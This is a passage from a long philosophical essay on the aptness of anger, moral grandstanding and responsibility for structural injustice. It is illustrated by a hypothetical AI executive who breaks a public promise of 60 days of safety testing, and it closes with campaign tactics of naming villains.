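Nussbaum's argument depends on step 1. If people can be angry without wishing for the wrongdoer to suffer, the other steps don't apply to them.

Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, asks readers to imagine that a friend has betrayed them. They might want revenge, but they might only want the friend to understand what she did. Understanding it would probably hurt her, but they would get no satisfaction from an unrelated harm, such as her breaking her leg. Srinivasan also cites the historian of philosophy Myles Burnyeat, who argued that Christianity weakened the ancient code of honor and made anger without a desire for revenge common. Aristotle's view that anger involves a desire for revenge may therefore have been true of the Greeks but not of us.

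The philosopher Laura Silva has developed a similar idea into a theory, arguing in *Is Anger a Hostile Emotion?* (2021) that philosophers were wrong to treat anger as hostile by definition. In a companion paper, "Anger and its desires", she proposes that angry people mainly want recognition, meaning that they want the person who wronged them to acknowledge the wrong. Cates (2024), in *Rethinking Anger as a Desire for Payback*, distinguishes three forms of anger, only one of which includes a desire to make the offender suffer.

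Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2011 Mario Gollwitzer, Milena Meder and Manfred Schmitt let people take revenge on a partner who had treated them unfairly. Revenge was satisfying mainly when the partner then sent a message showing that he understood why they had taken revenge. This suggests that recognition matters a lot, but since these people did take revenge, it doesn't show that they had no wish for payback.

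If Silva is right, Maya mostly wants Reed to admit in public that she broke her word. That is more decent than wanting Reed ruined, but much easier for a company to satisfy. Tang and Gray found that people are more willing to forgive a company when its chief executive apologizes. If most of the angry strangers want recognition, a tearful video from Reed might be enough, even if the 60 days stayed optional. People who want payback are harder to satisfy, so their anger could keep a campaign going for longer.

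### Noticing a wrong and judging it

The philosopher Glen Pettigrove thinks anger makes people worse at judging. In a 2012 paper he described psychological studies in which anger affected judgments that had nothing to do with its cause. In a passage that Srinivasan quotes, he wrote that someone angry about work is likelier to kick the cat and also "more likely to believe the cat deserves it." Pettigrove defends the virtue of meekness. A meek person is slow to anger and keeps wishing others well, but can still oppose them firmly.

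Pettigrove would therefore worry about what the angry strangers will believe next. They may decide that Reed never meant to keep the promise, or that her testers found something terrible and she hid it. Each would be a new accusation that needs its own evidence, but people who are already furious may not notice that they have none.

The American poet Audre Lorde thought anger could make people see more clearly. In *The Uses of Anger*, a speech to the National Women's Studies Association, Lorde (1981) called it "loaded with information and energy". She described a white woman at an academic conference who asked her to say how she felt, but less harshly, because otherwise the woman couldn't hear it. Lorde wondered whether her manner was the obstacle, or whether the woman was afraid that her life might have to change.

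Lorde was also angry about a practical problem that the organizers could have fixed that afternoon. The association had devoted that year's conference to responding to racism, but it refused to waive the registration fee for poor women and women of color who wanted to present their work. As in Reed's case, an organization had made a public commitment and then undermined it with a decision it did not advertise.

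Lorde distinguished anger from hatred, which she said aims at "death and destruction". Anger, she said, is "a grief of distortions between peers, and its object is change." She was talking to women she hoped to work with, and Olson (2011), in *Anger Among Allies*, treats the speech as a lesson in how allies can use anger and what its hazards are. So Lorde's account fits Maya's anger at the colleagues who knew about the nine days and kept quiet better than it fits the anger of strangers at Reed, whom they will never meet. Reed has much more power than they do and no particular need to listen.

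Lorde and Pettigrove could both be right, because noticing a wrong is different from judging how bad it is. Maya may have found the edited web page only because she was angry enough to look for it, but her anger doesn't make her a good judge of why Reed changed it. A sensible arrangement would let angry people raise complaints and give someone calmer the power to investigate them.

### Anger that is fitting but does no good

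In 1965 James Baldwin debated the conservative editor William F. Buckley at the Cambridge Union on whether the American dream had come at the expense of black Americans. Buckley conceded that their situation was "dastardly", but asked what good it would do to keep insisting on it. Srinivasan calls this kind of objection the *counterproductivity critique*. People who make it may agree that the angry person has been wronged, but say anger will only make things worse.

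Other defenders of anger answer that it often works. Srinivasan grants for the sake of argument that it usually doesn't, but denies that this settles the matter. She compares the critic to an unfaithful lover who says you shouldn't get angry because it will only make him cheat more. He may be right, but he has changed the subject from whether he wronged you to what your anger will do.

In Srinivasan's account, anger is *apt* when it is about a real moral violation that the angry person knows about, that violation is what makes them angry, and the anger is in proportion to it. Whether anger is apt does not depend on its consequences.

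Reed's critics could fail several of these conditions. If the web page only described what the company was doing at the time and promised nothing, the strangers' anger would be excusable but not apt, like anger at someone for missing a party they never agreed to attend. A rival chief executive who is furious mainly because Reed is taking his customers can point to a real wrong, but that wrong isn't what made him angry. Lifelong hatred of Reed over the nine days would be out of proportion. Maya seems to meet all the conditions.

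Fakhoury (2021) argues in *Oppositional Anger* that Srinivasan asks for too much, and that a person's reason for being angry doesn't have to match the fact that justifies the anger. On a view like this, someone who knows nothing about testing, and just feels that the company takes people like him for fools, might still be aptly angry.

Even if anger is apt, it is not obvious why that should matter when the anger does no good. Srinivasan compares apt anger with appreciating beauty. She thinks we would find something missing in a person who held all the right moral beliefs and did everything morality requires, but felt nothing about injustice. A skeptic will say that nothing is missing if the person always acts well, and that we are being sentimental about emotions. Srinivasan replies that the same doubt would apply to beauty and even to knowledge, since a skeptic could say that they too matter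 only for what they lead us to do. This reply is fair but unlikely to convince anyone who is willing to be skeptical about beauty too.

If apt anger is worth something, then people who suffer injustice often have to choose between feeling what their situation calls for and improving it. Srinivasan calls this forced choice *affective injustice*, a further wrong. Her examples include black parents who must choose between supporting their children's outrage at the police and keeping their children safe. *Calm Down, You'll Make It Worse* (2025), in a student philosophy journal, argues against Nussbaum that the demand for transition anger is itself an affective injustice.

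Srinivasan was writing about people whose anger gives others an excuse to ignore them, and she mostly set aside angry outsiders. A newspaper columnist who is furious with Reed is not in Baldwin's position, and telling him that his insults will lose votes for a testing law is ordinary tactical advice. It would be closer to what Srinivasan had in mind if Reed's company dropped Maya from the meetings about testing because she is "too emotional" and kept a calm colleague who never noticed the broken promise.

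Srinivasan also accepts that giving up apt anger is sometimes worth it, and that harm to other people can be a moral reason to do so. If Maya's shouting would defeat a law that protected millions, Maya probably ought to stop. Srinivasan would add that Maya gives something up by stopping, and that the people who ask her to calm down should admit it.

### Can people keep the useful part of anger?

The philosopher Myisha Cherry thinks that arguments about whether anger is good are usually too general. In *The Case for Rage* (2021), she sorts anger over racial injustice into five kinds, according to whom people are angry at, what they hope to achieve and what the anger leads them to do. She defends one kind, which she calls *Lordean rage* after Audre Lorde. Her subject is racism, so applying her categories to anger at an AI company stretches them, but most have a recognizable counterpart there.

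| Kind of rage | Whom it is aimed at, and why | A counterpart in Reed's case |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | Anyone at all, in order to lash out at the world | Someone decides that everybody in technology is rotten and smashes the windows of the nearest office |
| Wipe | A group that serves as a scapegoat, in order to be rid of it | Someone blames the company's foreign engineers and wants the government to deport them |
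| Ressentiment | The powerful as a group, in order to get revenge | Someone wants every AI founder ruined, whatever happens to the testing |
| Narcissistic | Whoever wronged the angry person, in order to get justice for that person alone | A large customer wants compensation for itself and ignores everyone else who relied on the promise |
| Lordean | People who commit injustice or go along with it, in order to change things for everyone | Maya wants the 60 days back and wants them to bind every company |

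In an interview with UC Riverside (2021), Cherry said that Lordean rage is appropriate when it "respects the humanity of the wrongdoer" and aims for a better world. By this test, anger at Reed's broken promise is appropriate, but contempt for her probably isn't. Cherry and Nussbaum would therefore support many of the same demands. But Nussbaum wants anger to give way quickly to planning, while Cherry wants people to keep it focused and strong because it motivates them.

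Literary Hub's *On Channeling the Rage of Audre Lorde to Combat Racial Injustice* describes studies in which angry people who could win a reward showed more activity in the left front part of the brain, a pattern associated with pursuing a goal. Seeking a reward in a study is very different from lobbying for a bill, so the surveys of protesters are better evidence that anger motivates political action.

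Cherry's sorting assumes that someone can have the good kind of anger without the bad kind. Cherry (2023) argues in *Feeling Revengeful* that people can be angry without wanting revenge. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, thinks the wish for revenge is part of anger and that philosophers who try to separate the two are fooling themselves.

In Callard's example, I steal from you on Monday, and you are angry on Tuesday. On Wednesday I return what I took, compensate you, apologize and promise never to do it again, and you believe me. Callard argues that you could still reasonably be angry on Thursday, because you were angry that I stole from you, and nothing I did on Wednesday changed the fact that I did. If the theft was a good reason for anger on Tuesday, it still is on Thursday and will be in ten years. Callard calls this the Argument for Grudges, and a review by Janning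 quotes her conclusion that you then have "reason to be angry forever."

Her Argument for Revenge is roughly that if I steal from you, I treat your loss as my gain, and if you then treat my loss as your gain, you hold me to the rule I acted on. In her view, this is how people hold each other responsible, and it is ugly. She ends by saying that "we can't be good in a bad world", so the wrongdoer damages the victim's morals as well as taking their property.

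*Boston Review* published Callard's essay with replies. Herman, in *What's Past Is Prologue*, accepts that being the victim of a wrong is often worse than the harm itself, but asks why the wrong should stay "eternally present". She compares a wrong to rot in a window frame, which might make her angry until someone repaired it. Achs, in *Accountability Without Vengeance*, argues that retaliation sends a clear message only because people are used to reading it that way, so a society could learn to send the same message by other means. Bloom, in *Choosing Violence*, agrees with Callard that vengeance is useful, since an animal that never struck back would be "a chump", but questions whether being useful makes vengeance rational. On a personal blog, Stone (2020) borrows an objection from Hume, who thought it was bad manners to publish a theory that encouraged dangerous conduct, even a true one.

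Herman's question seems hard for Callard to answer. The theft will always have happened, but the reasons for many emotions are permanent in the same way, and people don't usually think they should grieve for a parent as intensely after forty years as in the first week. Perhaps there is always some reason to be angry, but that reason weakens over time.

Callard's view would still matter for anyone campaigning against Reed. Suppose Reed apologizes, restores the 60 days and pays for an independent laboratory. Callard would say that Maya still has the same reason to be angry. This makes some practical sense, because voters would be wrong to treat Reed's next promise as a fresh start, though a written record of the old promise would protect them as well as a grudge would. If Callard is right that vengefulness comes with anger, organizers who use outrage to pass a testing law should also expect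 some of their supporters to want Reed hurt, even if the campaign doesn't call for it.

In *Anger Management*, Callard says that racism and sexism don't tend to make her angry and abuses of power don't reliably do so, although she can be furious about things that others consider trivial. She thinks that angry people and calm people each see only one side of justice.

### Grandstanding

Many people who condemn Reed online have little at stake, and some of them probably want to look good. The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke developed this complaint in a 2016 paper, "Moral Grandstanding", and a later book. People *grandstand* when they say something about morality in public largely to make others think they are morally impressive. They may believe what they say, and it may be true.

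Tosi and Warmke describe several typical forms. In *piling on*, people repeat a criticism that many others have made, to show that they are on the right side. In *ramping up*, they compete to make the strongest claim. For example, one person writes that Reed should restore the 60 days, another replies that anyone who cared about safety would demand her resignation, and a third says she belongs in prison. None of this adds information about the nine days. Some of the talk of Altman as a "sociopath" may have grown this way, though headline writers also wanted to attract readers.

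The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke argue that grandstanding, or using moral talk to seek status, pushes political groups apart, makes people cynical about moral talk and wears out their capacity for outrage. In 2019 they and the psychologist Joshua Grubbs reported surveys in which people who sought status this way also reported more conflict with others over politics. The surveys relied on self-reports and don't show that grandstanding causes the conflict, because quarrelsome people might both seek status and get into arguments.

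Neil Levy replied in the paper "Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous". Most people can't judge for themselves whether nine days of testing is dangerously short, so they sensibly look at how many others object and how strongly. Piling on adds to the count, and outrage shows how confident the objectors are. Levy therefore thinks that what Tosi and Warmke call a vice is often useful evidence.

The number of people objecting is useful evidence only if they have thought about the matter separately. If 10,000 people condemn Reed because one celebrity did, they are not much better evidence than the celebrity alone. Ramping up, in which people compete to sound outraged, also undermines the other half of Levy's argument, because strong language no longer shows that they are confident.

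Signaling can also be informative when it requires a sacrifice. In 2016 Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand found that people who gave up money to punish a selfish stranger were trusted more, and that they also behaved more trustworthily. A post about Reed requires almost no sacrifice, so it should earn less trust than Maya's complaint, which could lose her a job. Evan Westra argued in 2021 that virtue signaling can nevertheless help spread better norms. Even if people condemn broken safety promises only to look good, other executives will notice that breaking one now hurts their reputation.

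Tosi and Warmke advise against accusing particular people of grandstanding, because their motives are so hard to know. The accusation is also a convenient way to avoid the subject. If Reed's spokesman says that Maya only wants attention, he explains her complaint by her character and still hasn't said how long the testers had. Srinivasan describes people doing the same thing when they call an angry woman shrill, so that nobody has to ask whether she has a reason to be angry.

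Reed may have been grandstanding herself when she made the promise. Announcing 60 days of testing made her look more responsible than her rivals, and it required little sacrifice until one of them launched a strong model. The promise would have been better evidence of her intentions if she had paid a large deposit that the company would lose by releasing early.

### Which of these disagreements are about facts?

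All these philosophers could approve of Maya saying publicly what Reed promised and what she did, and most would want to stop it from happening again. Many of their remaining disagreements depend on facts that someone could find out.

Nussbaum and Silva disagree partly about what angry people want. Researchers could study this by asking the angry strangers how they would feel if Reed admitted everything but kept her money and job, and if she lost both but admitted nothing. Pettigrove and Lorde disagree partly about whether angry people notice more than they get wrong. Cherry and Callard disagree partly about whether real campaigners manage to stay angry for years without becoming vengeful. The surveys that linked anger and contempt to somewhat different kinds of action mildly support Cherry's view, but they can't show how a campaigner's anger changes over the years.

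Nussbaum cites Gandhi, King and Nelson Mandela as leaders who won without anger. Srinivasan doubts that President Johnson would have embraced King's program if he had not also worried about Malcolm X's angry politics, or that Gandhi and Mandela would have succeeded without angry followers. It is hard to tell from these cases whether anger helps, because nobody can know what would have happened in the 1960s without Malcolm X, and a few famous leaders are a poor sample of political movements.

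Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose a perfect study found that public anger at Reed made a testing law slightly less likely to pass. Nussbaum and Pettigrove would see that as another reason to let the anger go. Srinivasan would say the anger might still be apt, and that anger's critics now have to explain why the law matters more than that. If the study found that anger made the law more likely to pass, Nussbaum could welcome the law and still think it was a mistake to wish for Reed to suffer. Callard would say Maya had as much reason to be angry after the law passed as before.

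## Can one person be blamed for a structural wrong?

Reed is easy to blame because she made a promise. Suppose she had never made one, and every AI company gave its testers whatever time remained before the next launch. A model tested for only nine days might then hurt people even though nobody had broken a promise or the law. *Structural injustice* is unjust harm that many people produce by acting within social rules, often without any of them intending it. The best-known account of who is responsible for it comes from the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose book *Responsibility for Justice* was published posthumously in 2011.

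### Sandy's apartment

Young's lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. She has to move because a developer has bought her run-down building in the city to turn it into condominiums. Apartments near the mall cost too much, and the ones she can afford are so far away that she spends her savings on the down payment for a car. After two months she finds a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from work. The landlord requires a deposit of three months' rent, which is the usual policy. Sandy no longer has the money, and she may become homeless.

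None of these people has to be a villain. The old landlord sold a building he was entitled to sell, and the developer built what affluent buyers wanted. Young still denied that Sandy was just unlucky, like someone struck by lightning, because this kind of housing market predictably leaves many people in her position. Estlund (2020) calls the question of how something can be wrong without any culprits "the culprit problem."

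### Young's two models

Young thought that people usually approach such questions with what she called the *liability model*. They look for someone whose voluntary action caused the harm and who knew enough about what they were doing, then blame them, punish them or make them pay compensation. The model focuses mostly on the past, and finding one person guilty usually clears the other suspects. It also treats a wrong as a departure from an acceptable normal state of affairs, but in Sandy's city the normal state of affairs is the problem.

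She proposed a second model for these cases, which she later called the *social connection model*. Everyone whose actions help keep an unjust process going shares a responsibility to join with others to change it. This responsibility is mainly about the future and doesn't imply guilt. Even Sandy has some of it, since tenants in her position often understand the problem better than anyone else.

People don't all have to do the same amount. In the book, Young gave four considerations: how much power someone has over the process, how much they benefit from it, how strong an interest they have in changing it, and how well they can act with others. An official who sets zoning rules has power over the process. A well-paid renter benefits from it but has little power alone, while Sandy has a strong interest in changing it and hardly any power. Tenants may be able to do things through a union that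 none of them could do alone.

Young called the liability model indispensable, and thought people should blame and punish landlords who let their buildings decay and banks that refuse to lend in certain neighborhoods. But she denied that adding up such cases would explain why a whole city is short of affordable homes.

### Why Young distrusted blame

Part of Young's case against blame was practical. People who feel accused look for excuses or for someone else to accuse, and in a housing shortage those people are the lenders, builders, officials and homeowners who would have to cooperate on a remedy. *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame* (Guljar, 2026) quotes her term for this, "blame-switching", and her complaint that resentment lets those who blame "wallow in the past". Young also objected to accepting blame, since people who do so may become absorbed in their own guilt and character when they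 should be thinking about the rules.

AI executives already behave somewhat like this. Altman's former colleagues accuse him of deception, he points to the pressures of the race, and Musk sues him. Any agreement to slow the race would need all of these executives to sign it.

But a campaign may not need the cooperation of the people it accuses. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Barry and Ferracioli, 2013) points to the movement against sweatshops, which Young admired. It argues that blaming Nike by name made it easier for activists to mobilize ordinary shoppers, who could connect the accusation with the shoes they were wearing. Young may be right about how accused people react, and Barry and Ferracioli may be right about onlookers. The best approach therefore depends on who has to act next. An agreement among companies needs the executives' consent, but a law can bind them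 without it.

### What happens to people who do nothing?

In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum challenged its central idea, an objection separate from her argument about anger and payback. If someone ought to help change an unjust process and doesn't, Nussbaum wrote, then once the time has passed "she is guilty of not having shouldered her responsibility." If an executive could have backed a safety law in 2026 but stayed silent, Young's model seems to give him a new duty to the future in 2036 but no blame for his silence.

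Barry and Ferracioli add that this would be unfair to people who did their share, and would give everyone a reason to put off making sacrifices, since nobody would blame them for the delay.

Young's partial answer was that people should not be blamed for contributing to structural injustice, but that others "can and should" criticize them for doing nothing about it or for doing something useless. Smyth (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions*, defends her logic by suggesting that a responsibility could exist only while there is time to act, just as "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday without contradiction.

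Smyth's own objection is that people can't live by such a concept. If you tell kind-hearted homeowners that their choices help to keep Sandy out, but that you don't blame them, they will still feel ashamed and think you are annoyed with them. Smyth sees no social or psychological difference between blaming someone and criticizing them. People who care about an outcome feel bad when they fail to achieve it, so a model that rules out guilt also removes much of what would move them to help.

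Nussbaum's logic seems right for anyone who knew about the problem and had a reasonable chance to act. Young's model explains how a person can have a duty to fix something without having done wrong, but it needs blame, or something very close to it, for people who keep refusing to act.

### Powerful people and avoidable harm

The British political philosopher Maeve McKeown accepts much of Young's account but thinks it lets powerful people off too lightly. McKeown (2024), in *With Power Comes Responsibility*, divides structural injustice into three kinds:

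- *Pure* structural injustice is an unintended result of many people's actions. Nobody could have foreseen it, and nobody has the power to put it right.
- *Avoidable* structural injustice is foreseeable, and powerful agents could prevent or remedy it but don't.
- *Deliberate* structural injustice continues because powerful agents benefit from it and act to keep it going.

McKeown holds the powerful culpable for avoidable and deliberate injustice, but argues in *How to end the culture wars* (The Irish Times, 2024) that "it is wrong to blame ordinary people" for structures they can't control.

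McKeown classifies homelessness as an avoidable structural wrong and sweatshop conditions as a deliberate one. Barry and Ferracioli likewise trace much of Sandy's trouble to politicians who decided how much public housing to build and whether investors could keep apartments empty. Sandy's case, Young's main example of a wrong without a culprit, may therefore have several culprits, though her landlord is not one of them.

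It is often hard to tell avoidable injustice from deliberate injustice. A chief executive who lobbies against a testing law may want to keep a profitable arrangement going, or may sincerely believe that the bill is badly written. Finding out which requires evidence of his reasons, such as what he told his staff about the bill. It is much easier to show that he had the power to support it, and on McKeown's view having that power may be enough to make him culpable.

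### Criticism without a verdict

In *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice* (2021), the philosopher Robin Zheng offers a way to criticize people when nobody can establish how much blame they deserve. Zheng borrows a distinction from teaching between *summative* assessment, which a driving examiner uses to decide whether someone passes, and *formative* feedback, which a driving instructor gives to make someone a better driver.

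Blame is like the examiner's decision, fair only if the person broke a reasonably clear standard, had no adequate excuse, and the critic has good evidence of both. Blame for structural wrongs often fails these tests. Nobody can say exactly how much a professor at a rich university owes to the badly paid temporary teachers who make her research leave possible. A friend can still give her feedback, which requires only a gap between what she does and what a just university would be like. The friend might point to that gap by asking whether she has heard about the teachers' rally.

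The critic doesn't have to be blameless either, just as an athlete can advise a more talented teammate. This matters for AI because many critics use the companies' products, own their shares or work for them.

Zheng's example of feedback comes from August Wilson's play *Fences*. Troy is cheating on his wife, Rose, and his friend Bono remarks that Rose is a good woman. Troy bristles and accuses Bono of saying he doesn't measure up. Bono replies that he just doesn't want to see Troy "mess up", and Troy softens and thanks him. This is close to what Young hoped for from criticism without blame. But a columnist who criticizes Sam Altman is not an old friend talking in private, as Bono is.

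Zheng calls the case of political enemies a formidable objection and concedes that victims may be justified in blaming and resenting people who want an injustice to continue. Zheng also thinks powerful agents are more likely to deserve blame, because they are less bound by the constraints that excuse others. So the people most able to act on friendly feedback are often those who least need gentle treatment.

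People can also condemn a person and a system together. In 2014 a police officer, Darren Wilson, shot and killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. In a single chant, protesters there demanded that prosecutors indict and convict Wilson and declared that "the whole damn system is guilty as hell". Zheng thinks it can be right to condemn both, but does not claim to have established that Wilson was to blame. A grand jury declined to indict him, and the Justice Department brought no charges. This shows a risk of tying the two together, because many people treated the decision about Wilson as a ruling on the system too, although the case against the system did not depend on the evidence about one shooting.

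### Does a role excuse the person in it?

Defenders of an executive often say that anyone in the job would have done the same. The philosopher Sally Haslanger examines what this kind of explanation can show, using an example from Alan Garfinkel. A teacher announces that only one student will get an A, and Mary gets it by writing the best essay. Her essay explains why she got the A and the others didn't, but the grading rule, rather than anything about the students, explains why there was only one.

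Haslanger treats the grading rule as a structural explanation, and the distinction between structural and individual explanations also applies to AI companies. Reed's ambition may be part of the reason she cut the testing to nine days. But launches, customers and investors better explain why AI companies keep cutting their testing, and that explanation would probably be much the same with other people in charge. Both explanations can be true, because one is about Reed's decision and the other is about a pattern across companies.

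Neither of them settles whether Reed had an excuse. A bank teller who hands over the money at gunpoint and a chief executive who cuts testing to keep a customer are both responding to their situations. The teller has an excuse because nobody could reasonably expect her to refuse. Reed would have lost some business and perhaps her job by refusing, and people often expect someone to accept such losses when their decision could hurt others. An explanation by role shows what she stood to lose, but whether that loss was great enough to excuse her is a moral question.

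Roles also come with powers. Reed can set the testing schedule, tell the board she won't release early, or ask legislators for a rule that binds her rivals, and a junior engineer can do none of these. Marin argues in *Structural Responsibility* that people's positions in unjust structures give them the power to change those structures. In the 3:16 interview *Precarity and Other Feminist Philosophical Issues*, Zheng says that people are responsible partly because of "the social roles we occupy". On this view, others can expect more of Reed because of her position.

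Haslanger has argued that philosophers pay too much attention to individuals' unconscious biases, because structures better explain social inequality. Zheng, in *Bias, Structure, and Injustice*, replies that individual responsibility is still an important part of the remedy. Young was also wary of people using structure as an excuse. According to Smyth, her list of the ways people avoid responsibility includes insisting that outside forces give them no choice.

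### "If I did not, a rival would"

Whether a rival would fill the gap depends on the market and the kind of harm. If one would, the executive can argue that she is not responsible because the harm would have happened without her.

Young accepted something like this as a limit on liability. She thought people are liable for a harm only if it would have been smaller, or would not have happened, without what they did. Barry and Ferracioli answer that courts and legal theorists widely reject this test. If Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join, both are liable for the damage, even though the house would have burned down if only one of them had lit a fire.

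Legal theorists have a more careful test. An act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Helen's fire and a dry wooden house were enough, but the house alone was not, so Helen's fire counts. Alice's counts for the same reason. Suppose three companies each release an undertested model that lets criminals do the same damage. On Young's test none of them is liable, and the same would be true of 300 companies, but on the more careful test every one of them is a cause.

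Barry and Ferracioli also argue that if Jim hurts Sally, he is responsible even if John would have hurt her had Jim not done it first. They allow a narrow exception when someone inflicts a harm to prevent a greater one. AI companies sometimes appeal to a similar idea when they say it is better for careful people to build the technology than for careless people to do it. That could be a good reason to start a company, but it is a poor reason to cut the safety testing that was supposed to make the company more careful than its rivals, because the company then causes the harm it was started to prevent.

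Anyone who uses this excuse should also support a law that would remove the pressure, or be able to say what is wrong with it. If Reed really believes that she can't give testers 60 days while her rivals give them nine, a law requiring 60 days from everyone would solve her problem. If she lobbies against any such rule, she helps keep up the pressure she gives as her excuse. Zheng cites the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who argues that when businesses fail to agree on their duties in an urgent social problem, the government may decide for them.

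Some people would refuse to take part even if it made no difference. Smyth thinks many activists are moved by the thought that a thing may happen but "it will not happen through me". An engineer who resigns for this reason has not reduced the risk, though she may have made it harder for the next person to say that everybody goes along.

### Many hands inside one company

So far "Reed" has stood for everyone at her company. In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, which is that so many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for them. He thought people should ask what each person contributed and whether they acted knowingly and freely, and then examine each person's excuses. He rejected two common answers. One puts all the responsibility on the person at the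 top, who may have known nothing, and the other puts it on the whole organization, so that nobody in particular has to answer.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this may still leave something out, because a group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose Reed's board has three directors, and its rule is that a model may be released early if the tests so far have found nothing serious and the remaining tests are unlikely to find anything. The directors vote on each condition separately.

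| | Tests so far found nothing serious | Remaining tests unlikely to find anything | Own view of early release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | For |
| Berg | Yes | No | Against |
| Costa | No | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Against |

Both conditions pass by two votes to one, so under the rule the model is released early, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't be. If the model then hurts someone, Berg and Costa can say they opposed the release, and Ahmed can say his judgment was honest and he had only one vote. List and Pettit think the company itself can be responsible in such cases, because it faces a moral choice, can form judgments about that choice and controls what it does. If people could blame only individuals, nobody might be fully to blame for a serious wrong.

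The company's responsibility doesn't clear everyone inside it. List and Pettit think individuals can also be responsible for designing a group, belonging to it and carrying out its decisions. The directors adopted the voting rule, and Berg could have asked for a final vote on the release itself once she saw where it was heading. Drawing on the philosopher Larry May, Young said in her lecture that a company can be responsible for something without each member being responsible, but that people can also share a responsibility that each has personally, even if nobody can measure their separate parts.

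### Nine days of testing

Now suppose that the undertested model does help criminals steal the savings of several thousand people, and that a reporter finds out the following:

- Reed proposed the nine days, two weeks after a rival's launch. She told the board that she would probably lose the company's largest customers if it waited.
- The directors approved the release under their voting rule and did not ask to hear from the testers.
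- The largest investor had told Reed that its next investment depended on matching the rival within a month.
- Maya objected in writing. An engineer named Sam Ortiz shared her doubts but prepared the release as instructed.
- Two years earlier, a legislative committee had shelved a bill requiring 60 days of outside testing, after Reed and the rival's chief executive had both lobbied against it.

Young would separate the broken promise from the short testing. Reed told the public one thing and did another, and if she ordered the change to the web page, that is an ordinary wrong by an identifiable person. But companies across the industry were doing short testing, and all five groups contributed to it, so Young would ask what each could do now. Reed and the legislators have the most power. The investor benefits and can afford to change its funding terms. The staff have little power individually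 but a lot together, as OpenAI's employees showed when they threatened to quit over Altman's dismissal. The victims have the strongest interest in a new rule and would share the responsibility to campaign for one, though that might seem a lot to ask of people who have just lost their savings.

McKeown's categories lead to harsher conclusions, though much depends on timing. When companies first began to hurry their testing, perhaps nobody could have foreseen the results. By the time the committee was considering a bill, the danger was foreseeable and the legislators could have acted, so the injustice was avoidable. If Reed and her rival opposed the bill because short testing was profitable, the injustice was also deliberate. McKeown's approach would then make the two executives and the legislators culpable, and perhaps the investor too. It would not blame Ortiz, who had no power over the schedule,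 or the customers who bought the product. The directors are harder to place. They had the authority to stop the release and relied on what Reed told them, but they could have asked the company's testers.

On Zheng's account, the case for blame is strongest over the promise and the edited page, where the standard was clear. Reed knew what she had promised, so a critic can fairly demand an apology and a penalty. It is harder to blame her for the nine days alone, because no law or agreement set a minimum, and Reed could ask why 60 days is the right number when her rivals give fewer. A critic can still tell her that a careful company would allow far more than nine days, and ask what she would need from her rivals to go back to 60. The critic could ask the investor the same question. Maya might put a quieter version to Ortiz by asking whether he will sign the next objection with her.

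Smyth would expect Reed to hear all of this as blame anyway. Guljar would go further than feedback and allow *transformative sanctions*, penalties that aim to change an unjust arrangement and don't depend on proof of what someone deserves. For example, a court might take the decision about testing away from the company for five years. That would fit McKeown's view of the powerful, but Reed could reasonably object if the court did this only to her company while her rivals went on testing for nine days.

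If the committee revives its bill and the legislature passes it, the sixty days that Reed fell short of would change from an ideal to a rule that also bound her rivals. A chief executive who then released a model on the ninth day would be breaking that rule, and her critics could prove it from the dates alone. She could not say that the standard was unclear or that competition left her no choice.

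## What have campaigns against named executives achieved?

A shelved bill usually stays shelved until somebody campaigns for it, and many organizers think a campaign needs a villain. Several famous reforms followed attacks on rich and powerful men, but historians disagree about how much the attacks contributed.

### Why organizers want a villain

Saul Alinsky, an American community organizer, gave the best-known version of the advice to target individuals in 1971: "Pick the target, freeze it, personalize it, and polarize it." In *Mass Organizing Tactics*, an excerpt from his book *Rules for Radicals*, he explains that freezing a target means ignoring the target's complaint that others are also to blame. Alinsky admitted that this complaint is often "somewhat legitimate", but thought that if organizers accepted it, everyone could pass the blame along forever. He wanted the target to be a person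 because he thought people couldn't feel enough hostility toward City Hall or a corporation.

His model was John L. Lewis, who led the industrial unions of the 1930s and attacked Alfred Sloan, the president of General Motors, rather than the company. General Motors recognized the autoworkers' union in 1937, but only after strikers had occupied some of its plants for six weeks, so Sloan's bad reputation was at most a contributing factor.

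Alinsky's two conditions were that the target be vulnerable and that organizers have a solution ready in case the target suddenly gave in and asked them what to do.

The sociologist William Gamson reached a similar view by studying how working people talk about politics. In *Talking Politics*, Gamson (1992) argued that people join a movement partly because they see a situation as an injustice, and that seeing it this way requires "motivated human actors" who bear some of the blame. In a later chapter, *Constructing Social Protest*, Gamson (1995) pointed out that nobody gets indignant at the weather. People who blame their troubles on "the system" or "human nature" tend to put up with them, and even accurate criticism of the system can have this effect.

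But Gamson also warned that people may direct their anger at "easy and inappropriate targets" and miss the conditions that caused the harm. News stories often make this worse by exposing a few bad people, whose removal then calms the public. He thought organizers should choose targets who are connected to the wider problem and can affect it.

By that standard, a demand that Altman stop lobbying against a safety bill is better than a demand that he resign, since the bill would affect every company. Gamson's requirements for a target were looser than Alinsky's. The target could be a corporation or a government agency, and it could be under pressure from others as long as it had some part in the harm. So a campaigner can say that competition pushes Altman to cut corners and still be angry that he does it.

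Ketelaars (2016), in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, compared organizers' leaflets with the reasons that more than 5,000 protesters gave for coming to 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. When a leaflet blamed a specific person, party or organization, about 35 percent of protesters named the same culprit. The share was 22 percent when the leaflet blamed a general group such as "banks" and 13 percent when it blamed an abstract cause such as "privatization".

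This shows that protesters remember or share specific accusations more readily. It doesn't show that the accusations brought them to the protest, because Ketelaars surveyed only people who came. Her specific category also included political parties and governments, so we can't tell from it whether blaming a person works better than blaming an organization.

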